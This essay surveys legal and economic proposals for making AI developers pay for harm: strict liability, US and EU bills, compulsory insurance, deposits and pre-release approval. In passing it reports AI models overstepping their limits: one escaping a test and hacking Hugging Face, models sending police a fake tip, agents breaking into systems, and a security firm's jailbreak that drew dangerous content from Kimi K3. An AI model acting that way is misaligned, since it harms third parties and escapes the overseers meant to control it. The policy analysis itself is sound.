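Foreign developers may also avoid paying damages. According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks, assassinations and biological weapons. An American who won damages against a developer with no assets in the United States might be unable to collect them. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, and says stronger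 international coordination may also be needed.

### Slow courts and small firms

Injury cases often take years, and sometimes decades, to reach a final judgment. Most viable claims settle before then, so they set no precedent from which other companies could learn what to expect. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the threat of a long lawsuit can itself make a company careful.

Delay also makes damages matter less to a company deciding what to spend now. In the worked example, the precautions saved the developer $500 million a year. If the developer pays damages ten years late and discounts future money at 10% a year, those savings are worth only about $193 million today. That is less than the $200 million the precautions cost, so the developer would no longer take them. Interest on damages would fix this if courts also added it to punitive damages.

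Critics of AI liability often say that it would hurt small companies. Under a duty of care, courts can take a company's size into account, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* argues that they would probably not hold a small start-up to the same standard as the largest developers. Strict liability applies regardless of a company's size. To address this, the Future of Life Institute proposes limiting it to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, which leaves out ordinary start-ups and universities.

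A small company that does train a dangerous model is a bigger worry, because it has less to lose. If the developer in the example had $1 billion instead of $100 billion, it could never pay more than that for any accident, so the $3 billion awards would shrink to $1 billion. The precautions would then save it about $150 million a year, and it would not buy them. A large developer could also try to limit its liability by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, which would work unless courts held the parent company liable. The usual remedy is to require companies to have insurance before they start.

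The institute's bill has the same weakness even for large developers, because it applies strict liability only above a high threshold. To qualify, an accident must kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do at least $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over any 12 months. The threshold keeps everyday disputes out of court, but it also excludes most of the smaller accidents through which Weil hopes to make developers pay for catastrophes. Strict liability for the catastrophe alone gave the $100 billion company a reason to spend only $50 million.

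### Lawsuits or regulators

Van der Merwe and colleagues would give lawsuits a secondary role, for reasons beyond delay and limited assets. Some harms, such as interference in an election, do not harm a particular person or property, so nobody can sue over them. Judges and juries may lack the technical knowledge to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and the experts who could advise them often have close professional and social ties to AI companies.

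The effect of liability also depends on each company's own estimate of the risk, so the developers most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. If the developer in the example thought both kinds of accident were ten times rarer than they are, it would value the precautions at $50 million and leave them out. A regulator can require the same minimum precautions of every company, whatever the company believes about its own model.

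The three also worry that strict liability is more likely than negligence to discourage a useful release, because developers aren't paid for some of the benefits their models bring. For example, if a model finds security holes in free software that millions of people use, the model's developer earns almost nothing from this but would have to pay for any hacking the model did.

Weil believes liability is the best tool for most of the policy problems created by advanced AI. His main argument is that developers understand their models far better than any regulator does, and making them pay for all the harm gives them a reason to use what they know. He doubts that a regulator could write rules that guaranteed safety, short of banning models above a certain level of capability. He cites nuclear power as an example of a technology that engineers know how to make safe, but he thinks the combination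 of liability and detailed rules has almost entirely stifled it.

On innovation, he argues that customers who value AI will pay prices that include the cost of its risks. Liability would slow development only when expected damages came close to the benefits, and society should want caution in that case. This does not fully answer the point about benefits that developers aren't paid for, because people who benefit without being customers don't pay the higher prices. He proposes prizes and subsidies for one such benefit, safety research that all developers can use. A government could in principle subsidise other benefits too, but it would have to measure them first.

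The two sides agree on more than their main positions suggest. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts adapt to new technology faster than rule-makers in some respects, and that companies would find it harder to influence many courts than a single agency. They want lawsuits to continue even under strong regulation, because a developer that has met every official requirement would still have a reason to go further. Weil concedes that lawsuits cannot deal with election interference or with disasters that come without warning. The two sides still disagree mostly about disasters that no company could pay for, and there van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument, because Weil's solution requires frequent warnings that share a cause with the disaster and a court able to quantify the danger. Strict liability requires neither when a developer can afford to pay for the harm, and the case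 for it there is much stronger.

### The push in Washington

The Trump administration favors liability over new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, believe existing liability law would work better than new regulation. On 9 October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. The warning came just after Anthropic revealed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing.

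Existing law may not support this policy. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which prosecutors may not find when an agent breaks in without instructions. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Weil, who warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might then hold nobody responsible. Eastland adds that few precedents settle how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and the business using its model.

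Product liability, the law on defective goods, might fill part of the gap. It is stricter than negligence in some states, but it covers only products, and courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object. That may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a US court ruled that a chatbot app could be a product and let a claim over a teenager's suicide go ahead (UIC Law Library, *AI as a Product*).

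Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley had already proposed a federal version in 2025, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*. It has separate sections on the liability of developers and of the businesses that deploy their systems, and it requires foreign providers to register. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four grounds for a claim under the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The blog criticizes the bill for relying on "findings" about harm from chatbots when no court had yet decided who was liable. Even the strict liability claim differs from Weil's rule, because the victim has to show that the system was defective.

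After the Hugging Face breach, the Senate turned its attention to agents that hack. On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a hearing on attacks by rogue agents. He argued that when a recklessly made AI product shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, its makers should be responsible (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Most of the other Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that federal consumer protection law and state injury law could already support civil cases, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

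Hawley's own bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, does not go that far. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced it by 1 October, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. As 葉 describes the bill, it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to create criminal and civil liability for operators and developers. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

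*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability, but the bill's test of reasonable safeguards is close to negligence. Prosecutors and victims would not have to prove that a human intended the hack, but they would still have to show what the developer should have done. If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its models could hack, since it was testing them for that ability. The main question would have been whether its sandbox and its response to the June alert were reasonable.

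The criminal penalties could also help with the judgment-proof problem. Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison, and that threat deters them whether or not the company can pay damages. But courts reserve prison for personal fault, so it would do little to deter a careful company from taking a bad risk.

The proposal closest to Weil's came from the House a week later. On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before a bill is introduced. Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm done by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) notes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties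 to sue. These are parties with no contract with the developer, such as a company damaged by another company's agent. They would no longer have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take, which only the developer may know about. But strict liability alone would not enable a developer to pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets.

### The European Union's revised directive

Unlike Congress, the European Union has passed a law, though a narrower one than Weil wants. It revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the new rules are due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law by that date.

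The revised directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. A victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused her loss. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding whether a system is defective, a court can consider its ability to keep learning after its release.

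Several provisions help claimants who cannot easily find out how an AI system works internally. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or its causal role if the claimant shows that it is likely, though the company may rebut this presumption. A company's liability is not reduced if someone else, such as a hacker who exploits a security flaw, contributed to the damage.

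Developers can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. For frontier models, where understanding lags behind capability, the defence could excuse some of the accidents that Weil most wants developers to pay for. The directive also provides for compensation but not punitive damages, so it cannot charge a developer for a catastrophe that nearly happened. It does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that protects hobbyists but not a company that publishes a model as part of its business.

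The rules on who can claim limit the directive more than any of this. Only individuals can seek compensation, which covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used professionally. A family may have a case if an agent deletes their photographs, but the directive doesn't help companies whose servers an agent takes over. Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI, both because it is a company and because the research model that did most of the damage had never been on the market.

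## Insurance, posted capital and immunity for certified developers

Strict liability alone gives a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. Governments could require developers to insure themselves against such disasters, or to hand over money before they release a model. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, instead proposes giving developers that pass a private inspection immunity from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models.

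### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer has to pay for its customers' accidents, so it has reasons to prevent them. LawAI attributes this to ordinary market incentives, because an insurer that makes its customers safer keeps what it saves on claims and can charge lower premiums to win business from its rivals. That is why car insurers run safety courses and use devices that record how people drive.

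*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers have. They can charge each company according to its own risk, inspect its work, and refuse to cover it until it takes certain precautions. They can also leave the company to pay the first part of any loss, and refuse a claim if the company broke the conditions of the policy. For example, an insurer could have declined to cover OpenAI's hacking tests unless staff had orders to stop a run after an alert like the one on 27 June.

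Insurers also pay for research into accidents. American car insurers fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout points out that a few large insurers can organise this much more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could. (He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund his paper.)

Compulsory insurance can help with the judgment-proof problem, but only if the cover is very large. The $100 billion developer in the earlier example could halve its 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe for $200 million a year, but this would reduce its own expected losses by only $50 million a year. If it had to buy $300 billion of cover on top of its own assets, and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $300 million a year, or $150 million if the developer took the precautions.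 Its total saving would then be $200 million, just enough to pay for the precautions. With only $10 billion of cover, the saving would be $55 million, and the developer would not take them.

The insurance has to be compulsory because a company gains nothing by insuring itself against damages that it would never have to pay.

### When insurance lowers the risk

Insurance can also make people careless because someone else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the insurer in the example could not tell whether the developer had taken the precautions, it would charge the same premium either way, and the developer would have no new reason to take them. The developer would also have less reason than before to prevent accidents it could have paid for itself.

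Trout therefore asks how far a company's incentives were from the ideal before it bought insurance, and then whether an insurer is able and willing to correct them. He sees little room for improvement when the victims are the company's own customers, since customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy something else. He sees more room when accidents are rare and very large and harm strangers, who can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. One of his examples, from 2025, is a model that escapes from a test, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

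He finds several reasons why AI developers are likely to take too little care with these risks. They are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and they pay in advance for safety research that also helps their competitors. A bad accident at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's. A single insurer covering several developers would have a reason to pay for research they could all use.

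Some evidence from other industries suggests that compulsory cover works. Trout cites the economist Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling in Texas, where the state began requiring producers to post a bond or other security against environmental damage. About 5% of producers, mostly small ones, left the market, and those that left were more likely to have poor environmental records. Pollution fell sharply. But regulators and insurers had decades of experience with leaking wells, whereas nobody has experience with AI catastrophes.

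The record of cyber insurance is more mixed. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* credits insurers with raising security standards, because they make applicants fill in long questionnaires about their safeguards and charge less when those safeguards are good. Trout also collects cases of insurers that set prices too low to win customers, reduced safety to box-ticking or helped customers hide information. One study he cites found that lawyers managing the response to a data breach often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because victims could use a report in court. If AI insurers discouraged written reports of accidents, other developers would not learn from those accidents, so compulsory insurance would probably need to come with some protection for candid incident reports.

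Trout wants a narrow insurance requirement with high limits. It would apply to a few major developers and cover only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He hopes it would lead to a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Developers could not use a pure captive, an insurer owned by the only company it covers, because the risk would stay with that company. He thinks a broad requirement with low limits would be worse, and the worked example supports him.

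A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, which removes one cause of low premiums. It might be lenient with developers that own it, but each owner would be paying for the others' accidents and so would have a reason to object.

The insurer would still have to set a premium for a kind of accident that has never happened. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. Under a programme Congress set up in 2002, American insurers have to estimate every year what they would lose in hypothetical attacks. A similar exercise for AI would show how much an accident might cost and which insurers it would ruin. It would be much less useful for estimating how likely the accident is, which also affects the premium.

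### The nuclear model

The United States has insured nuclear power in a similar way since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A reactor's operator must arrange cover for almost all the harm an accident there does to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. If the regulator declares the accident serious enough, the operator and its insurers also give up most of their legal defences, which in effect makes the liability strict.

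Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, paid in yearly instalments of roughly $25 million. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to decide what else to do for the victims.

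Victims know whom to claim against, and every operator has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident, and no accident has yet required money from the shared layer of coverage.

The liability cap is the weak point, because operators have no financial reason to prevent damage above it. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than ¥20 trillion (well over $100 billion), several times what the American system could pay.

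An AI version would have far fewer members. If eight developers each owed $166 million, the shared layer would hold about $1.3 billion. To reach the $300 billion in the worked example, each would have to promise $37.5 billion, which some could not pay. The victim of an AI agent also may not know whose agent it was, whereas a nuclear accident happens at a known place with a known operator.

### How insurers treat AI now

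Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Policies used to cover some of these risks by default, because they did not mention AI. Fenwick, a law firm, finds that insurers now state what they cover and, more often, what they exclude. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The definition of generative AI in these forms includes every frontier model, because it covers machine-learning systems that can create content such as text, images or code, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

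Insurers do not have to use these forms. Jones Day (2026) adds that cyber and property policies may still cover some losses involving AI, although another insurer, Berkley, has written its own exclusion, which it calls "absolute". *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude damage from AI. A specialist interviewed by Insurance Journal (2026) in July expected exclusions to spread quickly to most types of policy, but said that nobody yet knew how broad they would be.

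General liability policies protect ordinary businesses, so the exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. A hotel whose AI booking agent gives a guest dangerous advice might no longer be covered. The hotel could then ask the model's developer to promise to cover the loss, and if the developer agreed, it would take back some of the risk.

Developers have little insurance. In October 2025 Semafor relayed a report that OpenAI had insured itself against new AI risks for perhaps $300 million, though sources disagreed about the figure. That is a thousandth of the cover in the worked example. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The IPO filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover others' losses without limit.

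EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses. Some developers have therefore considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. This may help victims, but it does not give an outsider a reason to inspect the developer. In an October 2026 filing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe might exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. Trout expected this problem, which is why he thinks the insurer he wants will not appear unless a law creates the demand.

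### Money posted before deployment

A developer could instead put its own money into an account controlled by an independent custodian, and forfeit the money if it released an unsafe system. No insurer would have to accept the risk, and the developer could not spend the money or move it to a subsidiary beforehand. Economists disagree about whether this or insurance is better. In the studies that Trout cites, holding assets tends to work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when the company mainly controls how bad it would be.

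Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out what a deposit would do in a race. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, are each trying to be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual work people do. If the system is misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue the goals its makers intended, the catastrophe hurts both rivals equally, no matter who deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

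- for the rival that deploys first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)(*C* + *D*) − *I*
- for the other: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*C*

*V* is the economic value of the AGI, and *S* is the share of it that goes to the rival that comes second. *π* is the probability that the system is aligned when it is deployed, and *I* is what the first rival has to invest. *C* is the cost of a catastrophe to each rival, and *D* is the deposit, which the first rival loses if the system is misaligned. (Tan's own symbols for the last two are *D* and *D*_private.)

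A rival wants to go first when the first payoff is larger than the second. They are equal at

*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / [*π*(1 − 2*S*)]

*C* cancels out because it appears in both payoffs. Holding back does not protect a country from its rival's catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race.

Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.3, with sums in billions of dollars. Without a deposit, *V*\* is 10/0.36, or 27.8. With a deposit of 100, it is 20/0.36, or 55.6, so the prize has to be twice as large for deploying first to be worthwhile.

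If each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe and the prize is worth 40, the expected payoff is −84.8 for deploying first and −89.2 for letting the other side deploy first. Both sides therefore race, even though each expects a loss. The deposit lowers the expected payoff for deploying first to −94.8, so they stop racing.

Tan calculates that if the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the deposit must be 2*C* for the rivals to wait as long as they should, because both suffer and each counts only its own loss. If the rivals were companies, the deposit would also have to cover the harm to everyone else. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still help, and he thinks the method suits disasters that people would survive, such as a power grid failure.

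Sharing the prize also slows the race. In the example, raising the loser's share from 30% to 40% has the same effect as the deposit of 100. If the two sides agreed to split the gains equally, neither would have a reason to go first.

These results depend heavily on when the developer loses the deposit. In the formula, it loses the deposit only if the system is misaligned, which has a probability of 1 − *π*. But Tan's text describes a rule under which a developer forfeits the deposit for any release without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. Under that rule, *V*\* for an uncertified release would be 110/0.36, or about 306. A developer with the certificate would get its money back, so the deposit would hardly affect it. The formula is right only if certifiers reject exactly the misaligned systems, and nobody can yet test reliably for misalignment.

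The model also assumes that both rivals have to post the deposit. If only the United States required one, the threshold for Chinese developers would stay at 27.8 and they would go first. Another assumption is that the rivals are equally safe. If each believes the other is more dangerous, *C* no longer cancels out, and the prospect of a larger catastrophe makes both hurry, because each thinks it is protecting the world from the other. Finally, a deposit due before deployment would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test.

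Tan is also more pessimistic than Weil about small accidents. He predicts that these warnings will not slow the race unless they lead governments to change what developers stand to gain or lose. Weil's punitive damages would change that, if courts or legislatures accepted them.

### Immunity for certified developers

Ball thinks the threat of lawsuits over misuse does more harm than good in frontier AI. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a swindler used its lines, and he thinks AI will become as basic to the economy as the telephone. Victims tend to sue whichever company has the most money, even if it was not the most at fault. He also worries that one bad ruling, from a judge and jury with no expertise, could set American developers back by months in their competition with China. He recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care centres and many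 others unable to afford or even find insurance.

His plan starts with a government commission that licenses private bodies to set safety standards. The commission would include the heads of agencies such as NIST, along with members appointed by Congress and the president. It would check that each body is competent and independent of the industry, but it would have no broad power to write rules. A developer could choose one of these bodies, or none. The chosen body would audit the developer once a year and certify it if it met the body's published standards.

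A certified developer would be immune from injury lawsuits over users' misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifying body withdrew the certificate because the developer had stopped following the standards. The commission would also audit the certifying bodies and could cancel a body's licence for, say, ignoring violations.

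The immunity covers only misuse. If a model escaped from its developer's own test and harmed third parties, they could still sue, so the plan would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit by Hugging Face. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply.

Ball wants several bodies to compete, so that they keep costs down and try new methods, such as using AI agents to monitor developers. One could specialise in open-weight models. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. Ball's safeguard is that when a body loses its licence, all its clients lose their immunity. If one client of a lax body caused a disaster, every other client would be open to lawsuits, which gives careful developers a reason to avoid such bodies.

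This would work better in an industry with hundreds of companies. With so few frontier developers, a body might have only one or two as clients and depend on their fees. If most developers chose the same body, punishing it would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits, so the commission would probably hesitate. Ball calls the measure a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

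The bodies would also need to hire experts from the companies they inspect. Ball suggests requiring these hires to sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from industry.

A harder objection is that some victims would get nothing. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves a gap in its safeguards, and a swindler uses the model to empty a pensioner's bank account. Today the pensioner might win a negligence case against the developer. Under Ball's plan she would have to show gross negligence or worse, or sue the swindler, who may have no money or live abroad. The developer would also have less reason to do more than its certificate requires.

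Ball answers that the courts compensate victims badly in any case. By his figures, only about half the money awarded in injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the US vaccine injury programme. But that programme pays victims from a tax on each dose, and Ball's plan has no such fund. A legislature could create one by making each private body post capital to pay victims when a client's model did harm, so the body would lose money by being lenient.

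Ball would also accept weaker forms of immunity. For instance, immunity could end once property damage reached $500 million, or above that point courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. Either change would restore the threat of damages for the largest accidents, but would not help the pensioner.

The plan is voluntary, so it works only if developers want the immunity. Under negligence law, a developer that takes the usual precautions already expects to win most cases, so immunity would mainly save it legal costs. If a legislature first made developers strictly liable for misuse, as Weil wants, the immunity would be far more valuable and developers would have more reason to submit to inspection.

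## Approval before release: an economic model and a Senate draft

Under Ball's plan, a developer that does not want immunity can release any model it likes. A government could instead require developers to get official approval before releasing a model. In 2026 US senators negotiated a more limited bill, which would let the government block a model it judged unsafe. Three economists have compared this kind of power with taxes and lawsuits and now think it can work better than either.

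### A test, then a decision

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) starts from the difficulties that nobody knows how much harm a new AI system will do until people use it, and that its developer may sincerely expect less harm than the regulator does.

In the model, a single developer has built a system and can sell it in two periods, the short run and the long run. In the first period, the developer can sell to everybody or run a beta test with a limited number of users. The test may reveal how harmful the system is, and a larger test is more likely to do so. In the second period, the system either goes on general sale or comes off the market.

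Selling to everybody at once is good for society if

*u* ≥ (*N* + *χ*) × *E*(*φ*²)

Here *u* is the system's value to one user, minus any harm to that user. *N* is the number of households, and *E*(*φ*²) is the expected harm from one user to each household. *χ* is the developer's own exposure to that harm, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as a household). An unregulated developer compares *u* only with *χE*(*φ*²), the harm to itself, so in a country of 100 million households it ignores almost all the harm.

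Suppose, with invented figures, that a million households would each gain $100 per period from a new system, and the developer can charge them the full $100. The system is probably harmless, but if it is dangerous, each user causes $10,000 of harm to other people per period. The regulator puts the chance of danger at 5%, so it expects $500 of harm per user. The developer puts it at 0.5% and expects $50. None of the harm falls on the developer.

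The regulator would not want a general release, but a ban would also be wasteful, because the system is probably safe and, if so, would be worth $100 million in the second period. Suppose a test with 2,000 users has a 10% chance of showing whether the system is safe, a test with 50,000 users has a 50% chance, and a test with 200,000 users is certain to show it. Each test user costs society an expected $400, and knowing whether the system is safe is worth an expected $95 million afterwards. The best test has about 70,500 users. It costs an expected $28.2 million and has a 59% chance of showing whether the system is safe, for an expected benefit of $56.4 million.

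If both periods count equally, the general formula for the best number of test users is

*n* = *κ*(*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)), up to a maximum of *κ*

*κ* is the number of users that makes success certain, and *α* reflects how much a small test reveals. *Λ* is the expected gain per household from learning the truth, divided by the expected cost of one more test user. In the example, *α* is one half and *Λ* is 95/400.

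| Rule | What the developer does | Net benefit, by the regulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Sells to everybody in both periods | −$800 million |
| Liability for all harm | Sells to everybody, then withdraws the system if it proves dangerous | −$305 million |
| Ban without a test | Sells nothing | $0 |
| Tax on expected harm, capped at revenue | Tests on 200,000 users | $15 million |
| Tax on expected harm, paid in full | Tests on about 77,300 users | $28.1 million |
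| Required test, then a decision | Tests on about 70,500 users | $28.2 million |

### Why taxes and liability fall short

In the model, liability leads the developer to choose the right test without being told if it agrees with the regulator about the risk and can pay for all the harm, because it then faces the same gains and losses as society. But the developer in the example expects to pay only $50 in damages on each $100 sale, so it sells to everybody at once. Limited assets have the same effect. If the developer accepted the regulator's 5% risk estimate but could never pay more than its revenue, it would expect to pay only $5 per sale.

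Under a tax on expected harm, the developer pays in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of that harm. In the example this works almost as well as approval. The developer runs a slightly larger test than it should because it is too confident that the result will be good. But the tax is $500 on a $100 sale. If the developer cannot pay more than its revenue, extra test users cost it nothing, so it recruits all 200,000.

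The tax is harder to set when the developer would suffer some of the harm itself. A worried developer already holds back and needs a smaller tax, so the right rate depends on what the developer believes. The regulator can't observe those beliefs, and every developer would have a reason to act worried. Guerreiro and colleagues find a tax that avoids this problem, but it takes at least all of the developer's revenue unless the test is exactly the size the regulator wants, which amounts to a ban on tests of any other size.

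Approval avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the developer's beliefs. The regulator caps the number of test users, and an optimistic developer will always want to use the full allowance. After the test, the regulator permits general sale or orders a withdrawal. The economists find that this works even when developers have limited assets. It also works when the system harms its own users in ways they overlook, as a manipulative chatbot might. The case for regulation is stronger when users overlook the harm, because they keep paying full price and the developer has even less reason to hold back.

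In the economic model, liability performs well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two broadly agree, and courts can enforce damages. The paper therefore does not recommend approval in every case.

### How the conclusion changed

The first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the developer also chose how novel a system to build, and more novel systems were riskier. Approval alone failed, because developers that bore little of the harm still chose systems that were too risky. Unlimited liability produced the best outcome. When developers could not pay more than their revenue, the best policy was to require testing and hold them liable, with no need for official permission to release. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* still presents this older result to general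 readers.

Guerreiro and colleagues added the disagreement between developers and regulators in a September 2024 revision. Testing plus approval still could not guarantee an efficient result, because developers chose what to build. Approval succeeds in their March 2025 version, which assumes that the system already exists when the model begins. The 2026 version keeps this assumption.

The newer result therefore does not refute the older one. A regulator that can refuse a finished system has limited influence over what developers try to build, and the threat of damages could help influence those choices. Together, the versions support combining approval with liability more than they support approval alone.

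The model also calculates the value of every policy from the regulator's beliefs, which favours the regulator. If the developer in the example is right about the 0.5%, selling to everybody at once is worth about $150 million, which is $87 million more than the $63 million under the test rule. If the regulator is right, the test rule is $333 million better than liability. On these figures, approval is the better choice if there is at least a 21% chance that the regulator's estimate is correct. If the possible harm were smaller, that chance would have to be higher.

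Finally, the regulator must be able to withdraw the system after the test. When release is irreversible, as with open-weight models, the economic model's rule is to permit systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected costs. A developer could offer an open-weight model through its own servers before releasing the weights, but that would not show what people might do after removing its safeguards.

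### The Senate draft

The Senate bill is known mainly from people involved in the talks. They told Reuters in September that it would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have. The bill would also override state AI laws, but its sponsors had not published the text, so it was unclear which ones.

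Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary would be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could do this before anyone was hurt, unlike a victim suing for negligence.

A power to block releases is weaker than a requirement for approval, because a model goes on sale if officials are too slow or too short of staff to examine it. Under an approval rule, the model stays off the market until officials agree. None of the reported terms includes the limited test and second decision that the economists' result depends on.

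The negotiators were Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models, and Stan reports that the senators were mainly fighting over who would run the tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered this bill the most likely route to a federal law in 2026.

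By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could not take up the bill before the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the new Congress in January (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

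### The House draft and Anthropic's proposal

In the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the release came days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

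The draft would cover frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. They would have to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and deployment decisions. They would also have to publish a safety report before deploying each new frontier model. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that developers would also have to report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, and submit to audits by private organisations that CAISI licenses. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also establish CAISI in law and give it about $100 million.

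These auditors resemble Ball's private inspectors, except that the largest developers could not opt out. According to descriptions of the draft, neither CAISI nor the auditors could stop a release. A developer could publish an alarming safety report and deploy the model anyway, though the report would help anyone who later sued.

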